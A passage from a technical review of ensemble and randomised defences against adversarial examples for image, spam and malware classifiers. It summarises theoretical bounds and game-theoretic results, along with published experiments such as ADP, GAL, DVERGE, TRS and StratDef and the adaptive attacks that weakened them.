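| Smoothness | Identical gradients (S = 1), % | Perpendicular gradients (S = 0), % |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| β = 50 | 20.0 | 12.6 |

Making the gradients perpendicular lowers the bound by only about 25 percent when β is 10 and 37 percent when β is 50, because an attacker can move in a direction halfway between the two gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, that direction is at 45 degrees to both and retains about 71 percent of the effect on each network. For small changes, the attacker can make up for the lost effect with a budget about 1.4 times as large. Against three networks with mutually perpendicular gradients, the budget must be about 1.7 times as large.

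Smoothness matters because a gradient describes a network only at one point. If the gradients change quickly, two networks can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have nearly the same decision boundary. An alteration that crosses one boundary would then usually cross the other.

The lower bound has the form

P(transfer) ≥ C − K · √(1 − S_min)

where S_min is the smallest gradient similarity over all inputs, and C and K are constants that depend on the networks and the attack. It assumes that both networks are β-smooth and that the attack fools F with at least a given probability. C is larger when the attack succeeds more often against F and when both networks make fewer mistakes on unaltered inputs. As the gradients become more alike, the guaranteed transfer rises towards C. Two accurate, smooth networks with nearly identical gradients must therefore share weaknesses.

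Making gradients point in opposite directions would lower the upper bound further, but *TRS* warns that such networks contradict each other instead of being usefully diverse. Its training method aims for smooth networks whose gradients are perpendicular to each other.

A designer with a mixed pool can't simply calculate these bounds. Calculating them requires the largest and smallest similarity over every possible input, which testing on a sample may miss. Decision trees also have no useful gradient, and an attacker who adds megabytes to a file isn't making a small change.

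### Proving that an ensemble is robust

Proofs about individual classifiers can sometimes guarantee the result of a vote. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) considers two voting rules. If the system accepts an answer only when all members agree, one member with proven robustness on an input is enough, because no alteration within the budget can make that member give a wrong answer. For a majority vote, more than half of the members need such a proof, for example two out of three.

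These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If every member has a weak spot and no two overlap, no member can be proved robust on its own, yet no alteration can change the result of the vote. The method therefore misses the main benefit that diversity could bring, and the paper acknowledges that it may substantially underestimate robustness when weak spots are mostly separate.

Randomised smoothing offers another kind of proof. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If a fraction p of the noisy copies get the right label out of two, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

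σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 80 to 90 percent increases this guaranteed distance from 0.42 to 0.64.

An ensemble can raise p because averaging several networks gives more consistent answers on noisy copies of an input. Horváth, Müller and colleagues found in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks increased the average guaranteed distance by 5 to 21 percent compared with their strongest member. In this case, combining classifiers worked better than keeping the best one, and the evidence is a guarantee rather than a simulated attack.

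The gain doesn't seem to require different kinds of classifier. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reports clear improvements whether the members were trained with the same method or different ones, and also attributes them to reduced variance. The guarantee covers only changes up to a certain distance, so it may be of little use against someone who can insert whole sections into a file.

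*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) weights the members of an ensemble to maximise a provable lower limit on the margin by which the correct class wins. These weights generally did better than equal weights, but for five networks of the same design, each trained on a different subset of the features, the best weights were all close to one fifth.

A theorem in *Soft Learning* (2026) appears to show that mixing algorithms makes an ensemble partly immune to attack. It applies to weighted ensembles that include decision trees, random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose output stays constant within each of many small regions. If these members hold more than half of the total weight and agree on the correct class, a gradient-based change can't alter the ensemble's answer unless it is large enough to move the input into another region for at least one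 of them.

The argument depends almost entirely on the last condition, which assumes that the attack leaves these members' output unchanged. This condition fails against the exact search that Kantchelian and colleagues built for tree ensembles, which looks for the nearest cell with a different answer. It can also fail against transferred attacks, as it did for the trees in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment.

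### Random choice: a game with two attacks

Suppose a spammer has two attacks, a and b, and the defender has two filters, which detect them at these rates.

| Filter | Attack a, % | Attack b, % |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 80 |

If the defender deploys A, the spammer uses attack b and the filter catches 20 percent. If the defender deploys B, the spammer uses attack a and the filter catches 30 percent. The best single choice is therefore B, which guarantees 30 percent.

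If the defender uses A with probability p for each message, and B otherwise, they catch 30 + 60p percent of messages altered with attack a and 80 − 60p percent of those altered with b. Both rates are 55 percent when p = 5/12. A spammer who knows this probability still can't push detection below 55 percent, as long as they can't predict which filter will judge the next message.

A single shared weakness removes the gain. If the spammer finds a third attack that both filters detect only 25 percent of the time, every mixture also detects it 25 percent of the time, which is no more than B alone guarantees.

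The guarantee can also mean catching less spam if attackers don't choose their attacks well. Against spammers who only use attack a, A alone catches 90 percent, while the mixture catches 55. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), which also recommends that defenders randomise, raises the possibility of an attacker who runs an automated script not tuned to any particular defence.

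### When the attacker chooses separately for each input

The 55 percent guarantee assumes that the spammer uses one attack, or a fixed mix of the two, for all messages. A spammer who can inspect both filters would do better to choose the attack for each message. On the following ten messages, the filters have exactly the detection rates in the previous table.

| Messages | Attack a fools | Attack b fools |
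|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 and 3 | neither | A |
| 4 to 8 | B | A |
| 9 and 10 | B | B |

If the defender uses A with probability 5/12, the spammer can target B on messages 4 to 10 and succeeds 7/12 of the time. On the first three messages, the spammer can fool only A and succeeds 5/12 of the time. Overall detection falls to 46.7 percent. Tossing a fair coin instead raises detection to 50 percent, because every message then gets through half the time.

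That even odds are best here is no coincidence. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that with two classifiers, the defender needs to consider only a fair coin or no randomness at all. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each classifier fail, and let q be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same alteration. A fair coin beats the better classifier if and only if

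q > |η₁ − η₂|

and the attacker then succeeds on a share (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2 of inputs. In the example, η₁ = 0.8, η₂ = 0.7 and q = 0.5, because messages 4 to 8 are the ones that the spammer can turn against either filter but not both. The formula gives (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, as before.

The theorem applies to any kind of classifier, any number of classes, and any closed and bounded set of alterations. It assumes that the attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities, but not which classifier will be drawn, and finds the best alteration for each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a large q is hard to achieve in practice because attacks transfer between classifiers.

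For larger pools, they sort the classifiers from the most to the least robust, so that η₁ is the smallest risk. Whatever probabilities the defender uses, the attacker's success rate can't be lower than the smallest of

η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …

For three classifiers that are each vulnerable on 30 percent of inputs, this limit is 10 percent. If the best is vulnerable on 20 percent and the other two on all inputs, the limit is 20 percent, so the defender should deploy the best one alone. With two classifiers, random choice can't help if one is more than twice as vulnerable as the other. A clear winner in a tournament is therefore a reason to select that classifier, while a near tie leaves more room for random choice.

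Random choice also can't do worse than always using the weakest member. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that ensembles that average their members' outputs lack this guarantee. Majority voting lacks it too, as the 45 percent in the earlier table shows.

### Can a fixed classifier do just as well?

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treated classification as a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks an alteration for every input. They proved that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, which would be a pair of non-random choices that neither side could improve on by changing its own. The best attack moves inputs that lie near the decision boundary, and the defender's best response is to change the labels the classifier assigns where those inputs land. The old attack is then no longer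 the best one, and the changed classifier has new weak points.

It follows that a defender can improve on any single classifier by using it most of the time and otherwise using a second classifier that is the best response to attacks on the first. In the paper's illustration, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but opens up four new ones, leaving seven. Random choice halves the success rate of six old attacks and adds three new ones that work half the time, leaving an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successful attacks.

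The proof assumes two classes and an attacker who doesn't randomise. It also assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty for each input they alter, or for the distance they move it. Without a penalty, an equilibrium can exist. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues later let both sides randomise and proved that approximate equilibria then always exist (*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, 2021).

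Pinot and colleagues also built a pair of image classifiers on this principle and reported 55 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone. Stronger attacks have since broken this defence, and Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem shows why the reported figure was too high. They note that an attacker can fool the second network on every image. The first network correctly classifies only 42 percent of images under attack, so no random choice between the two can exceed 50 percent.

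A later result seems to contradict the argument for randomness. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved that, with two classes, for any randomized classifier there is a fixed one at least as robust. If the randomized classifier chooses from a finite set, the fixed one is a weighted vote by that set. The proof assumes that the attacker faces no penalty and that the defender can use any such vote, even one outside the original pool.

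In the ten-message example, tossing a coin to choose between filters A and B catches half the messages. Flagging a message if either filter flags it catches all ten, because no alteration in the example fools both. Requiring both filters to flag it catches none, because the spammer can always fool one. The coin toss catches exactly the average of what these two voting rules catch, so at least one of the rules must do as well or better.

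The theorem also covers mistakes on legitimate mail. If A and B each wrongly flag 1 percent of legitimate messages, with no overlap, the coin toss flags 1 percent, the either-alarm rule 2 percent and the both-alarms rule none. Which voting rule is better overall depends on how common spam is and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also calculated exactly how much random choice gains over its members' average, and the gain equals the average "matching penny gap". For each input, the gap is the probability of drawing a classifier that some alteration could fool, minus the highest probability that any single alteration fools the classifier drawn. Random choice beats the best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average vulnerability and the best member's.

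Filters that use the same score with different thresholds have no such gap, because any alteration that fools a stricter filter also fools the more lenient ones. Linear filters with different weights can have a gap. In one small example, no single linear classifier gets the attacker's success rate below one third, but choosing between the two best with a fair coin toss lowers it to one quarter.

Random choice can still make sense because the defender runs only one classifier per input instead of all of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four image classifiers for random choice and measured 52.13 percent accuracy under attack. A fixed ensemble of four reached 52.15 percent but needed four times as much computation, while a single adversarially trained network of the same design reached 48.7 percent.

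With more than two classes, a fixed classifier may not match a random one. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed datasets on which random choice significantly lowers the best achievable risk. They analyse data with separate, countable points and identify three conditions on the arrangement of these points that must hold for randomness to help. The two-class result applies to a detector that only separates malicious files from harmless ones, but it may not apply to one that also names the malware family.

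These theorems are about the average success of a single attempt, but many attackers can try again. Each of the ten messages gets past the coin-tossing defender half the time. If the defender draws a new filter each time, a spammer who sends the same message three times has an 87.5 percent chance that at least one copy arrives. A fixed filter that has already blocked a message will also block identical copies.

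## Image-recognition experiments: ensembles trained to differ, and stronger attacks on them

An ensemble resists attack only if its members don't share too many weaknesses, and separately trained classifiers usually share many. Researchers have therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards an ensemble's members for reacting differently to an attack, then attacked the whole ensemble to see if it had become harder to fool. The main experiments, from 2017 to 2021, used image classifiers.

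These experiments bear only indirectly on mixing algorithms, because in most of them every ensemble member is the same type of neural network, usually ResNet-20, a small design with 20 layers. The members differ only in their random starting values and in what the extra training term makes them learn. A success would show that engineered differences help, but not that a decision tree and a neural network already differ in ways that help.

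Most of the results are for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. The ensembles usually average their members' probabilities for each class and pick the class with the highest average. Unlike in a majority vote, one very confident member can outweigh two doubtful ones. A budget of 1 percent means the attacker can change every colour value by up to 1 percent of its range. The usual budget for this dataset is about 3 percent, but several of the more impressive results are for 1 percent.

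Adding more networks to an ensemble does very little to help it resist attacks. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran white-box attacks with a 1 percent perturbation budget on ensembles of ordinarily trained networks. An ensemble of three classified 1.1 percent of the images correctly, and an ensemble of eight classified 2.8 percent correctly.

### Spreading out the wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains the networks in an ensemble to disagree about the wrong classes while letting them agree on the correct one.

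Shown a dog, each network assigns some probability to "dog" and divides the rest among the nine wrong classes. Treat the nine wrong-class probabilities of each network as a vector, scale it to length 1, and let V be the matrix that has these vectors as its columns. The diversity of the ensemble is then

D = det(VᵀV)

which is the squared volume that the vectors span. It equals 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if any two are the same. For two networks, it is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. As well as accuracy, training rewards

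α · H + β · log D

where H is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged output, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, and α and β are weights. The entropy term is essential. Pang and colleagues prove that without it, the best solution puts all the probability on the correct class and leaves nothing to spread.

With both terms and three networks, the best solution has each network divide its remaining probability among three wrong classes that the others don't use. If all three assign 0.7 to "dog", the first might assign 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, the second to plane, truck and cat, and the third to bird, deer and horse. This is meant to stop an alteration that pushes the first network towards "ship" from moving the others the same way.

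This method can't work for a detector with only two labels. Each network then has only one wrong class, so its scaled vector is always the number 1, and D is 0 whatever the networks learn.

Training with ADP took about 10 percent longer, and the error rate on unaltered photographs fell slightly, from 6.78 to 6.56 percent. Under a white-box attack of ten steps with a 1 percent budget, an ordinary ensemble of three kept 23.4 percent accuracy and the ADP ensemble kept 48.4 percent. The entropy term alone reached 43.2 percent, so the explicit diversity term added only about 5 of the 25 points, though networks trained with the entropy term alone also disagreed more than ordinary ones.

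In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained networks that Pang and colleagues had released. They thought it unlikely that ADP could beat adversarial training, as it appeared to in one comparison. They also suspected that ten steps were too few. Each step was only a tenth of the budget, so an attack starting from the original image could reach the edge of the allowed changes only if it never changed direction. The table shows the results as they improved the attack.

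| Improvement to the attack | Accuracy of the ADP ensemble, % |
|---|---|
| None (published attack) | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per image | 7 |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| Several attempts with the different attack | 0 |

The different attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Pang and colleagues had also tried several attacks, but three of the main ones were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. Tramèr and colleagues removed nearly half of the overestimate by changing a single setting.

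In tests by Yang and colleagues, ADP gave only limited protection against black-box attacks that use a surrogate, where the attacker has no access to the networks. With a 1 percent budget, an ADP ensemble of three kept 20.9 percent accuracy, compared with 9.6 percent for an ordinary ensemble, but with 3 percent both fell to zero. Mahmood and colleagues chose ADP for their own tests because it is claimed to reduce transfer, which these attacks rely on. Yang and colleagues found, however, that between 60 and 70 percent of the attacks that fooled one ADP network also fooled another. Training the networks to differ in their predictions for wrong classes on ordinary photographs did little to stop the same alterations from fooling them.

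### Turning the gradients away from each other

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, target transfer more directly. Their method trains networks to have poorly aligned gradients by adding a penalty, the gradient alignment loss (GAL), to the average loss of the networks:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos θₐᵦ)

The sum runs over all pairs of networks a and b, and θₐᵦ is the angle between their gradients. The largest cosine contributes most to the sum, so training concentrates on the pairs with the most similar gradients. Two networks could in principle have opposite gradients, with a cosine of −1, but the average cosine over all pairs in an ensemble of N networks can't be below −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five networks.

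Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only black-box attacks. Their attacker knows the training data and the networks' design, trains a separate ensemble of five networks as a surrogate, and alters images to fool it. The table gives the accuracy of each ensemble under the most damaging of five attacks, with a 3 percent budget.

| Members | Ordinary training, % | With GAL, % | Trained on attacked images, % | Both, % |
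|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-20 networks | 8.6 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Five networks of four designs | 10.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

The second row comes closest to testing a mixture of algorithms. With ordinary training, the mixed ensemble kept 10.6 percent accuracy and the uniform one 8.6 percent, so mixing designs made almost no difference. This is limited evidence against mixing, because all the members were neural networks and the attacker's surrogate contained the same mixture. An attacker who didn't know the mixture might have done worse.

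GAL helped both ensembles considerably, but training on attacked images helped more. The images came from attacks on a separate, fixed network, so this training resembles full adversarial training but takes less computation. Combining the two methods worked best. GAL lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 88.9 to 84.0 percent for the ResNet-20 ensemble and from 89.7 to 88.2 percent for the mixed one.

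Part of this gain remained in a stricter test. Yang and colleagues altered each photograph in 30 ways, using three surrogate ensembles and several attacks, and counted it as correct only if the ensemble being tested classified all 30 versions correctly. With a 3 percent budget, an ensemble of five GAL networks had 33.3 percent accuracy, while five ordinary networks had zero. The GAL ensemble's accuracy fell to 9.2 percent when the attacker also trained the surrogates with GAL, and to 0.5 percent under a white-box attack.

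Adding members to a GAL ensemble made it easier to evade in the black-box test with ordinary surrogates. Accuracy was 39.8 percent with three networks, 33.3 with five and 21.7 with eight. Even in the ensemble of three, two networks shared most of their weaknesses, with over 80 percent of attacks transferring between them.

The theory in *TRS* offers an explanation. Perpendicular gradients don't guarantee low transfer if they change quickly from one point to the next. The paper's training method therefore has two penalties. One is the absolute cosine between the gradients of each pair of models, which is smallest when they are perpendicular. The other is the length of the gradients, measured where the method finds them longest near each training image. Keeping the gradients short tends to stop them from changing quickly.

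To see which parts matter, the researchers removed some of them and ran a 50-step white-box attack with a 1 percent budget.

| Training penalty | Accuracy under attack, % |
|---|---|
| Similar gradients only | 0.0 |
| Similar gradients, and long gradients at the training image | 15.7 |
| Similar gradients, and long gradients anywhere near the training image | 50.5 |

Making the gradients differ did not help against this attack by itself. This fits the theory, but it also makes it harder to attribute the success of TRS to diversity. TRS searches for the worst point near every training image, which closely resembles adversarial training, and a network with small gradients is harder to fool even on its own. According to the paper, both penalties are critical, with smoothness contributing slightly more.

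TRS's accuracy hardly changed, at 50.2 percent, under one of AutoAttack's two slope-following searches, so the 50-step attack was probably not too weak. Doubling the budget to 2 percent lowered its accuracy to 15.1 percent. TRS did better in black-box tests, keeping over 25 percent accuracy with a 6 percent budget, while every other ensemble compared kept less than 6 percent. TRS's developers made all these measurements themselves.

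### Giving each network different fragile patterns

Yang and colleagues build on a theory by Ilyas and colleagues that separately trained networks tend to rely on the same fragile patterns in the data. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on these patterns, but greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. The DVERGE method instead allows each network to use some fragile patterns, as long as the other networks don't use the same ones.

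Training repeats the following steps for every network i:

1. Take a photograph s, say of a cat, and another photograph x, say of a dog.
2. Change the cat slightly until network i reacts to it almost as it does to the dog. In symbols, find the image z that minimises ‖fᵢ(z) − fᵢ(x)‖² without changing any colour value in s by more than ε, where fᵢ gives the signals in one layer of the network.
3. Train all the other networks to label z as a cat.

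The altered photograph still looks like a cat to a person, so the pattern that makes network i classify it as a dog must be fragile. The other networks learn to ignore this pattern. Network i doesn't, because it never trains on images made to fool it. This is the main difference from adversarial training.

DVERGE reduced transfer far more than the earlier methods did. With a 3 percent budget, only 3 to 6 percent of the attacks that fooled one network in an ensemble of three fooled another. The ensemble classified 91.3 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 93.9 percent for an ordinary ensemble.

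The black-box results also improved, and adding networks now helped. In the test with 30 altered versions of each photograph, ensembles of three, five and eight networks kept 51.0, 55.0 and 65.0 percent accuracy with a 3 percent budget. When the attacker also trained the surrogates with DVERGE, accuracy fell to 23.8, 26.7 and 32.0 percent. A black-box attacker who knows the method and has similar training data can therefore undo about half of the gain.

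The method also depends on the value of ε in the second step. Yang and colleagues found that raising it from 5 to 7 percent for an ensemble of five increased black-box accuracy from 57.2 to 66.5 percent but lowered white-box accuracy from 48.9 to 42.3 percent. The black-box attack had a budget of 3 percent and the white-box attack had 1 percent. With ε at 7 percent, 79 percent of the attacks on the second network also fooled the fourth, which a defender who looked only at average transfer could miss.

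DVERGE's white-box accuracy is lower than the figure Pang and colleagues first reported for ADP, but further testing has lowered it less. Yang and colleagues measured 37.4 percent accuracy for three networks under an attack with a 1 percent budget. When they increased the attack from 50 steps to as many as 1,000, accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. *TRS* later reported 37.1 percent for DVERGE under a similar attack.

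### Why low transfer doesn't stop a white-box attack

Yang and colleagues tested every method in the next table in the same way, on 1,000 test photographs with ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. The black-box attacker used ordinary ensembles as surrogates.

| Training method | Unaltered, % | Black-box, 3% budget | White-box, 1% budget | White-box, 3% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
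| ADP | 92.8 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 48.2 |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 44.1 |

Diversity helps mostly against black-box attacks. With a perturbation budget of 3 percent, DVERGE still classifies half of the photographs correctly when the attacker has to use a surrogate model, but almost none when the attacker has access to the networks themselves.

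At the same budget, a white-box attacker fools the DVERGE ensemble on nearly every photograph, even though only 3 to 6 percent of the attacks on one of its networks fool another. This is possible because the attacker can look for an alteration that works against all three networks together, while the transfer test uses images made to fool only one.

Suppose three linear classifiers each use a separate set of 100 pixels, give each pixel a weight of 1 or −1, and classify an image correctly by a margin of 2. Changing one classifier's pixels by 0.03 each in the worst direction lowers its margin by 3, so it misclassifies the image. The attack doesn't transfer to the other two, because they don't use those pixels. But the limit on the attack applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change all 300 pixels by 0.03 and fool all three classifiers.

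Under this kind of budget, classifiers that rely on completely different parts of the input may offer no extra protection against a white-box attack. If the budget instead limits the number of changes, a spammer facing three filters that each rely on a separate set of words has to spend part of the budget on every filter they want to beat. The image experiments may therefore understate how much diversity can help a spam or malware detector, where changes are often limited in number rather than size.

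### Combining many weak defences

Combining defences that work on different principles also creates diversity. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences together make a strong one by attacking three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked.

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few pixels. The developers reported that it correctly told altered images from unaltered ones 99.74 percent of the time, but the attacker in their test did not know about the defence.

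He and colleagues measured how far, in straight-line distance, they had to move an image to make the classifier get it wrong even after squeezing. The table shows the average distance for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with the settings the developers recommended or found strongest.

| Defence | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
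| Smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. Reducing the colours made the attacker change the image about three to four times as much, although the changes to the photographs were still too small to see. Smoothing didn't help. Warren He and colleagues found that combining the two was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

The second combination uses networks that specialise in different subsets of the classes, and it failed too. The third combines three independently designed detectors of altered images. Evading all three took barely more distortion than evading the strongest one alone. He et al. suggest this may be because images made to evade one defence often evade others.

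If a combination of defences is only about as strong as its strongest member, a defender who tests each one and keeps the best loses very little protection. These results are therefore stronger evidence against combining defences than against selecting one. But even the strongest defence was weak here, so selecting it would not have given good protection either.

Tramèr and colleagues included two other ensembles among their 13 defences. One makes its networks differ by giving them different tasks. Each class has a binary code, and each network learns to predict one digit of it. The ensemble chooses the class whose code is closest to the predicted digits. If every pair of codes differs in at least five places, for example, the ensemble can still find the right class when an attacker flips two of the predicted digits.

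The developers reported 57 percent accuracy with a 3 percent budget and nearly 40 percent with a 50 percent budget. The second figure can't be right, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same plain grey, and no classifier could then do better than guessing. The ensemble's final calculations had masked the gradient. When Tramèr and colleagues left these calculations out of their attack, accuracy fell below 20 percent. Aiming at each wrong class in turn, with five attempts at each, brought it below 5 percent.

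The other ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' outputs and followed the slope of the average. They expected to need a more refined attack, because fooling two of the three networks is enough, but this one reduced accuracy to 1.5 percent with a 3 percent budget.

*ATHENA* (2020) takes the idea of combining weak defences further. It trains each classifier on data altered by a different transformation. A new input goes through all the transformations, each classifier judges its own version, and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote. The researchers found that different transformations stopped different attacks and that two or three were unlikely to be enough against every attack, so they recommend using many different ones.

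As in the broader argument for classifier diversity, no single member has to be strong. *ATHENA* isn't among the 13 defences Tramèr and colleagues attacked, and is more varied than the combinations He and colleagues tested. The results for feature squeezing still give reason for caution, because its two transformations also complemented each other in theory. A convincing test would have to attack all the transformations and classifiers together, rather than show that each stops some of the standard attacks.

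### Spending the same computing on adversarial training

A defender could also use the computing power for adversarial training. Yang and colleagues report how long each ensemble of three took to train on the same graphics processor.

| Training method | Hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 |
| ADP | 2.0 |
| GAL | 7.5 |
| DVERGE | 10.5 |
| Adversarial training | 11.5 |

DVERGE and adversarial training therefore take similar resources to train, and both need three networks to classify each image. Adversarial training kept 48.2 percent accuracy against a white-box attacker with a 3 percent budget, compared with 2.2 percent for DVERGE. Against black-box attacks, it kept 73.2 percent, compared with 51.0 percent for DVERGE.

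DVERGE classified 91.3 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 77.2 percent for adversarial training. If all mistakes are equally harmful, adversarial training is the better choice once attackers alter more than about 23 percent of inputs with white-box attacks, or about 39 percent with black-box attacks. DVERGE may be the better choice for a system that rarely faces attacks and whose internals stay secret.

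Combining the two methods gives intermediate results. An ensemble of three networks trained with both methods was 81.4 percent accurate on unaltered photographs and 44.1 percent accurate under the white-box attack. With eight networks, accuracy rose to 85.0 percent on unaltered photographs but fell to 40.8 percent under the attack, because the diversity term is a sum over all the other networks and so counts for more in a larger ensemble.

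These comparisons are between ensembles of the same size, but a defender might not need an ensemble. Increasing the number of adversarially trained networks from three to eight raised white-box accuracy only from 48.2 to 48.9 percent. Dbouk and Shanbhag's fixed ensemble of four gained only about 3.5 points over a single adversarially trained network and required four times the computing per image.

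A single network with as much computing power as the whole ensemble would be a stronger baseline. Yang and colleagues themselves point out that adversarial training needs much larger networks to work well, which suggests that a defender with enough computing power for three or four small networks should also try one large one.

Some researchers claim that adding a new ensemble method to adversarial training improves on adversarial training alone. Pang and colleagues reported that adding ADP raised accuracy from 32.8 to 36.2 percent against an attack with a 2 percent budget, but they used the same ten-step attack that had made ADP alone look far more robust than it was. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

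## Experiments on malware, network intrusion and biometric systems

The networks in most of the image experiments differed only in their training. Researchers who study malware and network intrusions have built more varied pools, which include decision trees, neural networks and other algorithms, and in one case they used simulated attacks to choose the members. These experiments come closest to the proposal, but their attackers differ a lot in how much they know about the pool and whether they try to evade every classifier in it.

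### StratDef: simulated attacks choose the pool

With StratDef, the malware detector by Rashid and Such, the defender tests many classifiers with simulated attacks, as the proposal recommends. The defender then keeps several of the best, rather than only the most resilient, and picks one at random for each file.

1. Train the candidates. Rashid and Such started with a decision tree, a random forest, an SVM and a neural network. They then added hardened versions, mostly by adversarial training with different numbers of altered samples.
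2. Simulate the attacks. They trained four surrogates, one of each type, and ran 11 kinds of attack on them. A program reversed any change that was likely to break the malware and kept the samples that still fooled the surrogate. This produced 4,608 altered samples for Android and 5,640 for Windows.
3. Build test sets in which the share of altered samples rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The rest is half ordinary malware and half harmless software.
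4. Score every candidate on every test set.
5. Select the members. One version of StratDef keeps the five highest scores at each step. Another keeps the highest-scoring decision tree, random forest, SVM and neural network, so that the pool stays varied.
6. Set the odds of using each member.

The score in the fourth step is

S = accuracy + F1 + AUC − false alarm rate − miss rate

Accuracy, F1 and the miss rate all improve when a classifier catches more malware, so the formula counts detection three times. In the heaviest attacks, every test sample is altered malware. With no harmless files to flag wrongly, the rankings favour classifiers that flag too many files.

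Rashid and Such compared three ways of setting the odds. The simplest gives every member the same chance. The second ranks the members by score and makes the odds proportional to rank, so four members get 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The third treats the choice as a game, like the earlier example with two filters and two attacks. It calculates the odds from how often each attack evades each member and how accurately each member classifies ordinary files.

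The simulated attacker has the defender's training data and knows the features, but not which classifiers StratDef contains. The exception is the strongest attacker, which uses only the groups of altered samples that evade StratDef's members most often. It can therefore pick the best of the existing attacks, but doesn't design a new one against the whole pool.

The table shows the share of altered malware that each detector caught when this strongest attacker altered every sample.

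| Detector | Android, % | Windows, % |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of StratDef | 52.6 | 100 |
| Single models with heavy adversarial training | over 50 | over 90 |
| Majority vote of StratDef's members | at most 30 | over 90 |
| Neural network without protection | 7 | slightly more |

All the detectors did better on Windows, probably because the attacker could only add features there. On Android, the attacker could also remove some.

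StratDef beat the best single models on Android by at most 2.6 points. On Windows, two of the adversarially trained models performed about as well as StratDef. Rashid and Such say their defence can raise accuracy by more than 50 percent, but this seems to be a comparison with unprotected models, such as an SVM that caught only 2 percent of the altered Android malware. A defender who deployed only the best adversarially trained model would have got nearly all the benefit.

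The vote did badly on Android, but the comparison isn't quite fair to voting. The game-based version of StratDef gives most members no chance of being used, and against the strongest attacker it used at most 30 percent of the pool. The vote counts every member equally, including the weak classifiers that StratDef effectively excluded. A vote among only the classifiers that StratDef uses would have been a better test.

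Keeping one model of each type did only slightly better than keeping the top scorers. Choosing among the members with equal odds did clearly worse than either of the other methods. In this experiment, giving weak members little or no weight mattered much more than having members of different types.

Rashid and Such used the same simulated attacks to set StratDef's odds and to measure its performance, which is the weakest point of the design. Some of StratDef's small lead over the single models may therefore come from fitting the odds to the test attacks.

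A separate test used an attacker who could see only StratDef's verdicts. The attacker queried StratDef, trained a neural network on the answers and attacked that network. On Android, 16 percent of the attacks succeeded on average and 19 percent in the worst case. On Windows, fewer than 1 percent succeeded. These figures are more reassuring, but a single neural network is a poor imitation of a system that switches between several kinds of classifier.

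### A stronger test of StratDef and three similar defences

Rashid and Such (2023) followed up with a tougher test in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, attacking StratDef and three other systems that change the classifier they use. MTDeep, like StratDef, picks its classifier by solving a game. Morphence keeps a set of slightly altered neural networks, uses the most confident one and replaces the set after a certain number of queries. DeepMTD checks whether enough of its networks agree, and builds new ones when the system is idle.

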